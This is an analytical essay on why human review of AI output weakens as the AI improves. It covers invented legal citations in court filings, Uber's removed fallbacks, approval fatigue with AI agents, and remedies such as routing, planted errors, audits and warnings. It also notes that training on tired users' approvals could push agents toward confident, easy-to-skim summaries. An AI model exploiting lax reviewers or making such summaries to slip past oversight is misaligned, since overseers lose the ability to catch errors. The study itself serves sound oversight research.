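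These entries give little information about the typical cost of an uncaught error. Charlotin notes that he does not track all fake citations. Vaquill found a sum of money in only 158 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000, but these sums mix penalties with fee awards. The cost also depends on what the lawyer does after someone finds the error. One federal appeals court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

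The expected cost of an error also depends on how likely someone else is to discover it. Suppose looking up a citation takes $20 of a lawyer's time and a sanction costs her $3,000. If every invented citation leads to a sanction, checking a citation saves money on average when the chance that it is invented exceeds about 0.7%. If only one in ten invented citations leads to a sanction, that threshold rises to about 7%. Some lawyers may skip the check because they expect that nobody else will check either.

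### A murder case sent back

Hannah Payne received a life sentence and a further 13 years for murdering Kenneth Herring and falsely imprisoning him. She asked a Georgia court for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, drafted a proposed order denying the request, which contained citations invented by AI. The trial judge adopted much of the draft, including the invented citations (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2026). When Payne appealed, Leslie again cited cases that did not support her argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026).

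In May 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court threw out the order, sent the case back and suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months. A court must now decide again whether a woman convicted of murder gets a new trial, while she and the victim's family wait. Nobody knows yet whether the judge would have refused the request if the order had relied on real authorities.

Leslie and the judge should both have caught the error. Leslie apologised for failing to verify the citations, so she seems to have been another lawyer who did not check. The judge was reviewing a prosecutor's draft and may not have known that AI was used. Before AI, a judge had little reason to suspect that a case cited in a lawyer's draft did not exist. If reliability made the judge less careful, it was probably the past reliability of lawyers. The Supreme Court urged trial judges to keep AI in mind when they review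 proposed orders.

### Whether rarer errors cost more

None of these cases or experiments compares the harm from uncaught errors before and after an AI improved. The claim that each error does more harm when errors are rarer therefore rests on arguments for why this would happen, some better supported than others.

The most common argument is that developers and reviewers remove the obvious errors first, which leaves the convincing ones. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* makes this argument but doesn't measure what either kind of error costs. The argument can also mislead, because the average cost per error can rise while the total cost falls. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 90 obvious errors that would each take 10 minutes to fix later, and 10 subtle ones that would each take 600. The average is 69 minutes per error. If a new model makes only the subtle errors,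 the average rises to 600 minutes, but the total time to fix them if none are caught falls from 6,900 minutes to 6,000. If reviewers were already catching all the obvious errors, the new model changes neither the number of uncaught errors nor the average time to fix them.

Subtle errors may also be less harmful. A revenue figure that is wrong by 1% is harder to notice than one that is ten times too high, and usually matters less.

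Some of the errors that get through are easy to catch. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors from court cases. Of these, 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Invented cases are the easiest of the three to expose, yet the people who filed these didn't catch them. The analysis probably undercounts misdescribed cases, because a judge notices them only by reading the decision.

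A better-supported argument is that an error does more harm if someone finds it late, after other work depends on it. The Georgia order is one example. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, describes another from a dog custody dispute. The trial court's order included invented cases, and the losing side's lawyer pointed them out only during the appeal, after the other side had cited them again. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives an example that didn't involve AI. In 2020 the World Health Organization paused part of a major drug trial because of a paper, later retracted, whose data nobody could verify.

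There is good evidence that errors spread and that spreading makes them expensive, but none that they spread further when the AI is more accurate. How far an error spreads seems to depend more on whether the next reader checks it. Feldman's invented cases were caught after two days because another defendant's lawyer looked them up, while Leslie's became part of a court order because the next reader didn't look them up.

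A third argument is that people remove fallbacks once they trust the system. Uber did remove two. About five months before the crash, it went from two operators per car to one. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

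This is strong evidence that a missing fallback can make an uncaught error deadly. But Uber removed its fallbacks for practical reasons, not because its system had proved reliable. It turned off the car's built-in emergency braking because that system's radar and Uber's interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. It dropped the second operator because a new tablet had made it easier to record events, and with one operator per car it could run more cars. The idea that reliability itself leads organisations to drop their fallbacks is still mostly theoretical. It is supported by models such as that of Singh and colleagues, in which a firm invests less in its employees' skills as it expects the AI to improve.

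Finally, people may give a trusted system riskier work. Suppose a user delegates any task on which the expected loss from an error, q × c, is at most 6 minutes, and accepts the output unread. With an error rate of 1%, she delegates tasks on which an error would lose her up to 600 minutes. If the rate falls to 0.1%, that limit rises tenfold, to 6,000 minutes.

Here each error does more damage because she made a reasonable choice, and she also gets more work done. It becomes a problem if she overestimates the AI, or if the AI is worse at the harder tasks than its record on easy ones suggests. The evidence is thin. In Anthropic's data, experienced users more often let a coding agent act without approval. Anthropic suggested that they might also be giving it harder tasks, but did not measure how much damage an error in those tasks could do.

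### More output

The number of escaped errors can rise even when each output is safer, if people produce enough more. If output triples while the escaped-error rate halves, for example, 50% more errors escape. Naito's theoretical preprint cites a study of more than two million preprints in which researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%. To keep the number of escaped errors from rising, their escaped-error rate would have to fall by 19% for the smallest increase and 47% for the largest.

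That calculation treats the escaped-error rate as independent of volume, but reviewers have limited time. Suppose a reviewer has 2,400 minutes a week and, as in Lijo's example, takes five minutes on average to find an error. With 200 drafts a week, she can spend 12 minutes on each and catch 91% of the errors. If 10% of the drafts contain an error, about 1.8 errors escape each week. If the AI's error rate then halves but the number of drafts triples, she has only 4 minutes per draft and catches 55% of the errors, so about 13.5 escape. At that volume, the AI's error rate would have to fall to about 0.7% to bring escaped errors back to 1.8 a week.

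Some evidence suggests that reviewers become more lenient when time is short. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

Hiring more reviewers may not be enough to keep up with the work. Naito calculates that if the work to be reviewed grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. He presents the growth rates as assumptions, and limits his argument to fields where anyone can submit work and no mechanical check can establish whether it is correct. Court filings are one of his examples, though a computer can at least check whether a cited case exists.

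More uncaught errors don't always mean more harm overall. If the extra drafts replace work in which people would have made more mistakes, the total number of errors can fall. If the drafts are additional work, their benefits have to be weighed against their errors. Naito argues that the absolute number of serious failures is what matters in high-loss fields. That is a reasonable rule for a court or patent office that has to deal with every failure, but by the same rule a safer car would be worse if people drove it so much more that the total number of serious crashes rose.

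### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose a thousand offices have to answer the same question, and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. If a different person answers in each office, about ten offices will be wrong, and almost certainly no more than twenty or so. If all the offices use the same AI model and get the same answer, there is a 99% chance that none is wrong and a 1% chance that all thousand are. The average number of wrong answers is ten either way. But the shared model does more damage on average if a thousand failures at once are more than a hundred times as damaging as ten, for example because there are too few people to repair them all.

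Shared errors also defeat the usual remedy of asking more than one source. If three independent advisers are each wrong 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority of them is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Three copies of one model that always agree are wrong 10% of the time. The same applies to estimates of a quantity. If n estimates each have a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

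σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If a hundred estimates are independent, the correlation between their errors (ρ) is zero and their average is ten times as accurate as a single estimate. If ρ is 0.5, averaging a hundred estimates removes less than a third of the error, and adding more hardly helps.

Feldman's three rounds of AI review may have had this problem. If each round had independently removed half of the invented cases, the first draft would have needed 112 of them for 14 to remain, but the brief cited only 60 cases in all. The rounds may have shared a blind spot, or Feldman may never have asked the AI to check whether the cases existed.

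Real errors are rarely as uniform as in these examples. A model can answer differently when users word a question differently, and people share errors too, because they learned from the same textbooks or find the same targets hard to see. Court and crash records can't show how closely the errors of one widely used model coincide, so researchers would have to measure it.

In Tempe, Uber's software could not anticipate pedestrians away from crosswalks. Every test car running the same version had this flaw, whereas a human driver's oversight is limited to that driver. Uber could also fix every car with one change. After the crash, it reprogrammed the system to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and in a simulation of the crash the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

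## Measures meant to keep people checking

Organisations can change what the people supervising an AI see, what they have to do before they approve something, and what they learn afterwards. They have no way to correct all of these people at once, as Uber could correct the software in all its test cars after the Tempe crash.

### Approval prompts for AI agents

An AI agent may delete a file or send a payment, so reviewing its finished work can be too late. Many agents therefore ask the user to approve actions as they go. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who answer these prompts become unable to judge what they are approving.

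A person who uses an agent has to finish her own task while also deciding whether each step the agent proposes is accurate and safe. To decide, she needs to know the agent's plan, what it has already done and which tools it is using, and this information arrives faster than she can read it. As approval requests pile up, she stops paying close attention to them, which is called approval fatigue. She falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice at it, so over time she becomes less able to spot a bad step even when she is alert.

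Mitchell and colleagues add that a tired user's approvals may also harm the AI. If developers count approvals as successes and train the agent on them, the training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim.

The claim about fatigue has the best support. In Anthropic's test, people refused fewer of the dangerous commands that came late in a session. The claim about lost skill is weaker, because the evidence on experts is observational and contested, and Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a possibility. Their summary, "oversight degrades the overseer", combines two causes. Approving requests tires people, and a break can fix that. Skill fades because the agent has taken over the work, and it would fade just as much if the user never had to approve anything.

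Mitchell and colleagues propose measures for both developers and employers. Developers would let the agent take harmless actions without asking, group related actions so that the user can judge them together, and have software check whatever doesn't need human judgement. Before a consequential action, the user would record her own view or answer a question such as what evidence would change her mind. Employers would plant known errors, audit past approvals, schedule breaks, have people regularly do the task without AI, and stop rewarding sheer output.

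These measures depend on each other. Adding a question to every approval would make the fatigue worse unless the number of approvals falls. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day and one of them is harmful. If software can safely approve 90 of them, the user can spend ten times as long on each of the remaining ten, and the harmful one makes up 10% of what she sees instead of 1%.

These measures also have drawbacks, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Recording how long people take over each approval is workplace surveillance, and a reviewer who knows she is being timed can just wait before clicking. Early evidence also suggests that people like a system less when it discourages over-reliance.

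Airports have years of field data on planted errors, and researchers have run experiments on warnings, weaker AI and dividing cases between people and AI. Mitchell and colleagues ran no trials themselves, and use research on related problems to argue for audits, for giving reasons before approval and for unaided work.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Letting software approve harmless requests is a form of routing, in which the machine settles the clear cases and people decide the rest. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) works out the best way to divide cases in an online fact-checking experiment.

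Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment began in mid-2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements scored 0.7 were true.

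In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's score in view. At a score of 0.5, where the AI favored neither true nor false, people were right 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, they were less accurate than the AI. People and the AI were equally accurate at scores of 0.33 and 0.69. The best design therefore automatically labels statements false below 0.33 and true above 0.69, and leaves the rest to people, who also see the score. People would decide a little under half of the statements.

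The second stage tested this design and four others on new participants. The table adds the AI's accuracy on its own.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's score | 68.9% |
| People, with the score | 72.3% |
| People, with a three-level signal instead of the exact score | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without the score | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with the score | 74.9% |

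The best design beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points. It also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, counting automated statements as zero. Showing people the score on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

People put in less effort when the AI was confident. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the score was 0.5. Part of this gap may exist because statements that are easy for the AI are also easier for people. The second stage gives a cleaner comparison because the same kinds of statements appeared with and without the score. People who saw no score spent about 48 seconds per statement on average. Seeing the score cut people's time by 7.0 seconds when it was above 0.75, by 4.4 seconds when it was below 0.25, and by about one second in between.

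The lost effort did little harm. In an analysis they had not preregistered, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it made people's own judgement measurably less accurate only on statements the AI scored below 0.25. Overconfidence mattered more. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's score would have raised it by only 0.1. Routing therefore helped in this experiment mainly by stopping people from overruling correct answers, and much less by keeping them alert.

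A confident AI can still be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues' figures imply that the automated statements were right roughly 85% of the time, so about 8% of all statements were errors that nobody reviewed. Having people review the automated statements would not have improved accuracy, because on those statements people changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones.

But routing works only if the scores reflect how often the AI is right. Suppose an organisation gives the AI a new kind of statement, and the ones it scores at 0.9 turn out to be true only half the time. Under routing, nobody reads those statements, so nobody notices. The organisation can correct the scores only if someone checks a sample of the automated cases. Many tasks also don't produce a usable score. For example, a drafted report may contain forty claims without giving a probability for any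 of them.

Agarwal and colleagues also predicted results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, assuming people would respond to its scores as the 2024 participants did to GPT-4o's. With web search, Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best design would still send 13.9% of statements to people but would be less than half a percentage point more accurate than Sol alone. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's scores, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The researchers also examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database, so its true accuracy is probably higher and people could probably improve on it even less.

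### A deliberately weaker AI

If people relax because the AI is good, an organisation could give them a worse one. Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters is the main support for this idea, but the recruiters with the weaker AI did better only on a score that included their confidence, and even that difference was not clear.

Agarwal and colleagues' data suggest that making AI scores less informative would not improve fact-checking. People were right about 73% of the time when the score was 0.24 and 79% when it was 0.81. If the researchers had mixed equal numbers of these statements and shown the average score, about 0.53, for all of them, the scores would not have been misleading, but they would have been less informative, like those of a weaker AI. At scores near that average, people were right only about 63% of the time. In general, people did at least as well with more information as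 with less, even though they put in less effort. Agarwal and colleagues point out that Dell'Acqua's result would require people to do worse with more information, so the effect may differ between tasks.

A weaker AI also makes more errors, so using one reduces the errors that get through only if reviewers catch a larger share of them. If reviewers catch 60% of errors from an AI with a 5% error rate, 2% of outputs still contain an error. With a 10% error rate, they would have to catch more than 80% to get below 2%, and they would have more than twice as many errors to repair.

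### Planted errors

An organisation can raise the error rate that reviewers see without using a worse AI, by inserting known errors and removing them afterwards. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to images of passengers' bags.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how threat image projection works. The system adds a false threat to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was planted. If it was, she inspects the bag again without it, in case the bag also contains a real one. If not, staff search the bag. The system also tells screeners when they miss a planted threat (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). In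 the European Union, screeners who catch too few planted threats have to do extra training.

Planting errors lowers the criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before she reports an error. In the earlier example, an ideal checker with a sensitivity of 2 missed 90% of errors when 1% of outputs were wrong. If planted errors raise the share of wrong outputs she sees to 4%, and missing one is as bad for her as missing a real one, she misses about 72%. Out of 1,000 outputs with ten real errors, she catches about three of the ten instead of one. But the organisation has to insert and remove 30 planted errors, and she raises about five false alarms instead of fewer than one.

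Planted errors also let a reviewer estimate how many of the AI's errors she misses. Suppose she finds real errors in 2.1% of her drafts and catches 14 of 20 planted ones. Her detection rate is about 70%, so the AI's true error rate is nearer 3%. This estimate is rough because it rests on just 20 planted errors, and it holds only if they are as hard to find as the real ones.

#### What the airport data show

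Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores on these images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past them. Screeners who caught more planted threats were more likely to catch the real items. An earlier study found this link in one dataset but not in another.

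This is good field evidence that planted threats measure skill, but it doesn't show that planting makes screeners find more real threats, because the airport used the system throughout. Testing this would require covert tests with planting switched on at some times and off at others. The evidence for better detection comes from experiments such as those of Wolfe and his colleagues, in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised both detection and false alarms. Epping and colleagues got a similar result when they showed image labelers more positive test cases.

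For reviewers of AI drafts, measuring skill this way would be slow. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the threats were not too easy. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill. If r₁ is the reliability of a test, a test k times as long has a reliability of

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

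Buser and colleagues say that a score's reliability should be at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when the score has consequences for the person being scored. By the formula, that takes about 170 planted threats for 0.8 and 390 for 0.9. A busy screener sees that many quickly. A reviewer who reads 20 drafts a day, 3% of which contain a planted error, needs about eight months to see 100 planted errors and two and a half years to see 390. By then her employer will probably have changed the AI model.

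Planted errors also have to look real. In one study, screeners thought that about a third of the planted images contained artefacts and looked unrealistic. A reviewer who can recognise planted errors may learn to find only those. The planted errors should therefore resemble the ones the AI makes, which change from model to model. Kinds of error that nobody plants stay as rare as before, and players of the airport scanning game missed most of the rarest items even though they found plenty of others. An office would also need a reliable way to remove planted errors, because a wrong dose inserted to test a doctor could reach a patient.

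### Random audits

In an audit, a second person rechecks a random sample of approved outputs and tells the first reviewer about any missed errors. Audits use real errors, so nobody has to invent realistic ones, and they can include cases that were routed past human review. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses that colleagues made with an AI tool. They distinguish this slower oversight from correcting individual outputs as they appear. Like Mitchell and colleagues, they propose audits but do not test them.

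In the model of a user who learns only from the errors she sees, her checking dwindled to nothing when the AI erred in 3% of drafts. If audits reveal about 12% of the errors she misses, her checking can settle at a steady level instead. With a 1% error rate, audits would have to reveal about 85%, which means rechecking nearly everything. These figures apply if she merely counts the errors she hears about. She needs far less auditing if an auditor samples a tenth of the drafts and tells her that two errors in the sample mean about twenty overall.

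Small audits can also miss rare errors entirely. If 1% of approved drafts contain an error, an audit of 50 drafts has about a 60% chance of finding none, even if the auditor never overlooks one. A reviewer who hears that her last 50 drafts were clean may reasonably conclude that she can check less. At the times given in Lijo's example, auditing 50 drafts would take more than 12 hours.

Audits can also make an error matter more to the reviewer. The worker in the earlier example lost only 60 of the 600 minutes that an escaped error wasted, so checking was worthwhile for her only above an error rate of 10%. If her employer audits one draft in five, and she loses a bonus worth 500 minutes of her time for each error the auditor finds, she loses 160 minutes on average per escaped error, and her threshold falls to 3.3%. This works only if the employer carries out the audits and acts on them. Uber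 recorded its test drivers on video, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Shaw and Nave, whose participants rejected twice as many of the AI's wrong answers when they were told immediately whether they were right and earned money for accuracy. An audit result that arrives weeks later may have much less effect.

### Warnings and reasons

The simplest remedy is to tell people to be careful. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Check the box!*, a laboratory study of 93 people, mostly psychology students, who acted as hiring staff. For each of two jobs, participants chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated them. The researchers put three wrong ratings in each task, which participants could discover only by opening the applicants' pages.

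One group read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the ratings. Another read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. A control group read neither message.

In the first task, the warned group opened 15 pages of detail on average, compared with 8 in the control group, but spent less time on the applicants' overview pages (121 seconds against 234). In the second, they opened about twice as many records of applicants' interviews with a chatbot. Their choices were no better. They picked 4.4 of the five suitable applicants in both tasks, while the control group picked 4.1 and then 4.5, differences that could easily be chance. But the warned group rated their own decisions higher, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7.

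The warning led to some extra checking and more confidence, but no measurable gain in accuracy. Participants were already choosing more than four of the five right applicants, which left little room to improve, and a group of about thirty people is too small to detect a slight gain. Across all participants, those who opened more of the applicants' pages chose better. Still, an employer who relies on warnings risks making reviewers more confident without making their work more accurate.

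The message about responsibility changed neither checking nor accuracy. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that participants in any experiment expect someone to judge them, so the message may have added little. They also cite flight-simulator studies in which people who were responsible for their overall performance or accuracy followed the automation's mistakes less often. People who learned what automation bias is and why they should verify did better than people who were only prompted to verify. Crews of two were as prone to the bias as people working alone.

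Showing people failures may work better than describing them. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, people who had seen the automated aid make a mistake kept checking it. Employers could begin reviewers' training with drafts that the AI got wrong, but reviewers may then distrust an accurate AI and change correct answers. A warning that gives the error rate for each kind of task would help them more than a statement that errors are possible, but someone has to measure those rates first.

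Requiring a reason before each approval goes further, because the reviewer has to find something in the output to write about and may notice a problem while doing so. Kupfer and colleagues' second message is only loosely similar, because participants expected to explain themselves after the task and were not made to stop when deciding. Their result is therefore weak evidence against requiring reasons.

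A reviewer can also satisfy the requirement without thinking, by pasting the same sentence every time or asking the AI to write the reason. The requirement takes time on every output, right or wrong. If a reason takes one minute and the error rate is 1%, the reviewer spends 100 minutes for each error that the requirement could catch. If it leads her to catch a further 20% of all errors, each extra catch takes more than eight hours. With Lijo's figure of ten hours for an escaped error, that is barely worthwhile. It makes more sense to require reasons only for approvals in which an error would be very damaging, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

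### Regular work without AI

Periods of work without AI are meant to preserve a reviewer's skill, so that she can still recognise a mistake next year. They are not meant to make her more careful today. Mitchell and colleagues also see them as protection for the organisation, which might otherwise end up with nobody who understands the work well enough to supervise it.

Some evidence suggests that skills may fade, but it doesn't show how much practice would preserve them. The airline pilots studied by Casner and colleagues had more trouble with the thinking behind manual flight than with the controls, so practice sessions for reviewers would probably have to exercise judgement as well as routine skills.

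Quality also drops while people work unaided. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person makes errors in 10% of tasks when she works alone, and that 2% of tasks go out with an error when she reviews an AI's work. If she works alone one day in ten, the overall error rate rises to 2.8%, an increase of 40%. As the AI improves, this loss of quality grows, and she also gets less practice from her usual work.

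An employer could avoid the extra errors by using old cases with known answers. The reviewer would work through them alone and then check her answers against the known ones, so no client would depend on the result and she would get feedback that ordinary review seldom provides. This would still take a lot of paid time. The employer could spend less by having her practise on some live cases, writing down her own answer before she sees the AI's, which also keeps the AI's answer from influencing hers. However, she would save little time on those cases, and an employer who bought the AI to save time might soon drop the rule.

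## How to value a gain in benchmark accuracy

Organisations choosing between AI systems usually know how each one scored on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that the system answers alone. A higher score means a lower error rate on those questions. The value of this improvement to a user depends on how much she checks the system's answers before and after it.

### The value of one accuracy point

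In Lijo's example, a user loses 600 minutes whenever she misses an AI error. If she is calibrated, she loses about 18.3 minutes per task when the AI's error rate is 10%, 5.9 minutes when it is 1%, and 0.6 minutes when it is 0.1%. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% therefore saves her about 1.4 minutes per task for each percentage point gained, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% saves her about 5.9 minutes per point. On a leaderboard, the first gain looks ten times as large as the second.

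As long as she still checks, her total loss per task is κ × ln(q/q†) + κ + q × R. Differentiating with respect to q gives the value of one percentage point of accuracy, which is (κ/q + R)/100 minutes. That is 0.6 minutes at a 10% error rate, 2.6 at 2%, and 6 at the checking threshold of 0.85%, and it stays at 6 below the threshold. When errors are common, she catches most of them herself, so a better AI mainly saves her reading time. Once she has stopped checking, every error the AI avoids saves the full 600 minutes.

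If an escaped error led to a loss of 6,000 minutes, she would still be checking at a 0.1% error rate. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy would save her 12.4 minutes per task, and going from 99% to 99.9% would save almost as much, 11.6 minutes. Lijo concludes that checking time follows the logarithm of the error rate, whereas leaderboards show accuracy on a linear scale. In his example, each halving of the error rate saves about 3.5 minutes of checking, until she no longer checks at all.

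Review time also limits what a better model can be worth. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's own work 39% of the time. OpenAI announced that frontier models could do such tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every draft, even perfect drafts would make the work at most 3.6 times faster. With GPT-5, and with experts redoing every rejected task from scratch, the work would be 1.12 times faster. On these figures, each extra percentage point of acceptable drafts saves about 4 minutes per task. If drafts became good enough to use without review, that would save another 109 minutes at once.

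### An upgrade that hurts

These values assume that the user knows the AI's error rate. A user who estimates it only from the errors she catches stops checking altogether once the true rate falls below four times the checking threshold, or 3.4% in this example. The table compares the value of one accuracy point, in minutes per task, for this user, a calibrated user and a user who never checks.

| Change in error rate | Calibrated user | Learns only from errors she catches | Never checks |
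|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 5% to 3% | 1.4 | −1.7 | 6 |
| 3% to 1% | 2.8 | 6 | 6 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 5.9 | 6 | 6 |

The upgrade to 3% hurts the user in the third column because it leads her to stop checking. Any upgrade from 5% to between 2.4% and 3.4% would hurt her too. If she knew the true error rate and acted on it, the upgrade to 3% would save her about 3 minutes instead.

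Her employer could easily miss the loss. She spends about 8 minutes per draft on checking and repairs at a 5% error rate and none at 3%, so a study that timed her work would find that the new model saves about 8 minutes per draft. The benchmark would also show an improvement. Only someone who counted the errors in her finished work would see the harm. The upgrade would do no harm if half of the errors she missed came back to her, because she would then keep checking.

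### Multiplying two failure rates

One response to the limits of model-only scores is to combine the model's failure rate with a person's. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) proposes this in criticizing LabSafety Bench, which tests whether AI models can identify laboratory hazards. The benchmark's developers judged current models unsafe to deploy, partly because none exceeded 70% accuracy on this task. Radpour replies that if a researcher spots 80% of hazards and the AI spots 70%, they both miss only 20% × 30% = 6%. If a tired researcher spots only half the hazards, the AI reduces the failure rate from 50% to 15%, so an AI that would be unsafe on its own can make a laboratory much safer.

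The product has the same form as the escaped-error rate, q × (1 − s), with the person's miss rate held fixed. If a person always misses 20% of hazards, each one-point gain in AI accuracy lowers the failure rate by 0.2 points, whatever the starting level. But if the AI improves from 70% to 80% and the researcher relaxes and spots 70% of hazards instead of 80%, the failure rate stays at 6% (30% × 20% before, 20% × 30% after). Radpour mentions automation complacency and says that the benefit depends on people acting on the AI's warnings, but his figures include neither.

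Multiplying also assumes that the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), three people voted on each item and were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI was right 65.3% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 13% of items. With Anthropic's Sonnet as the AI, both were wrong on 22%.

The paper gives the correlation between human and AI errors as φ = 0.41, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. If two parties miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the hazards, the share that both miss is

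m₁ × m₂ + φ × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂))

With φ at 0.41, about 13.5% of hazards would get past both the researcher and the AI in Radpour's example, instead of 6%. Laboratory hazards may produce a different correlation. Radpour calls correlated errors the most dangerous case and expects them when people defer to wrong AI output. He thinks they are much less likely when the AI only audits what a person has already done. That seems right if the person finishes looking before she sees the AI's answer, but someone reviewing an AI's draft can't do that. Her employer needs to know how often she catches the AI's own errors, because a rate measured on other people's mistakes would leave out the correlation.

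### Whether the most accurate AI is the best teammate

Two AIs with the same error rate can also leave people with different amounts of work. An early statement of this point comes from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, which appeared at a major AI conference in 2021. In their model, the AI gives an answer and states how confident it is. The user either accepts the answer or ignores it and does the task herself. A correct result earns 1 unit, a mistake loses β units, and doing the task herself takes λ units of effort. If she is right a share a of the time on her own, she should accept the answer whenever the AI's confidence is at least

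a − λ/(1 + β)

In their main experiments, a is 1, λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so she accepts at 75% confidence or more.

An invented example shows how a less accurate AI can then be more useful. Out of 100 cases, AI A gives high confidence on 50 and is right on 49 of them, and it gives low confidence on the other 50 and is right on 37, for an accuracy of 86%. AI B gives high confidence on 70 and is right on 69 of them, and it gives low confidence on the other 30 and is right on 15, for an accuracy of 84%. The user accepts the high-confidence answers and does the other cases herself. She accepts one wrong answer from either AI, but she does 50 cases herself with A and only 30 with B, so she earns 73 units with A and 83 with B. A's extra correct answers don't help her because they are all in the low-confidence cases, which she does herself.

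Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the user's payoff instead of accuracy. They used two types of model on two artificial datasets and four real ones about credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, which made twelve comparisons. The *expected* payoff, calculated from the model's own probabilities, rose in ten of the twelve. The *actual* payoff, calculated from which answers were right, rose in three of the four comparisons on artificial data and fell in all eight on real data. On one of the credit datasets, the retrained model was uncertain about every case, so the simulated user handled them all herself and earned less than with the more accurate model.

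Bansal and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the two measures, which remained when they searched exhaustively among simple models. When they searched directly for the highest actual payoff, any gains on real data were under 0.01 units. The argument that accuracy is the wrong target is therefore sound, but their results don't show that sacrificing accuracy would help anyone in practice. They also simulated the users, assuming that people behave rationally and believe the AI's stated confidence, and they call for tests with real people.

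Later work has mostly tested a related claim, that AIs of equal accuracy differ in usefulness. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), participants got advice from AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC measures this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Raising the AUC by 0.1 increased the team's gain over the better of the person and the AI working alone by about two percentage points. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) reports that in image classification the gain was 2.1% when the person and the AI were about equally good at knowing when they were right, and 5.8% when they differed most.

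Neither experiment compared a less accurate AI with a more accurate one. Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters did, but it found only weak evidence that the less accurate AI led to better decisions. People working with a more accurate AI probably do better in most cases, but a small difference in accuracy can matter less than a large difference in how well the AI's confidence predicts its mistakes.

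### The same accuracy with different amounts of review

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, show how large that difference can be. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. An audit might ask, for instance, whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence, and the researchers assumed that a clinician would review every verdict below some confidence threshold. If a share v of the verdicts skips review and a share p of those is right, and reviewers get a share h of the rest right, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

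v × p + (1 − v) × h

For each system, the researchers used half the cases to choose the threshold that needed the least review to reach a target reliability. They then tested that threshold on the other half, and the system qualified only if they could be 95% confident that it met the target.

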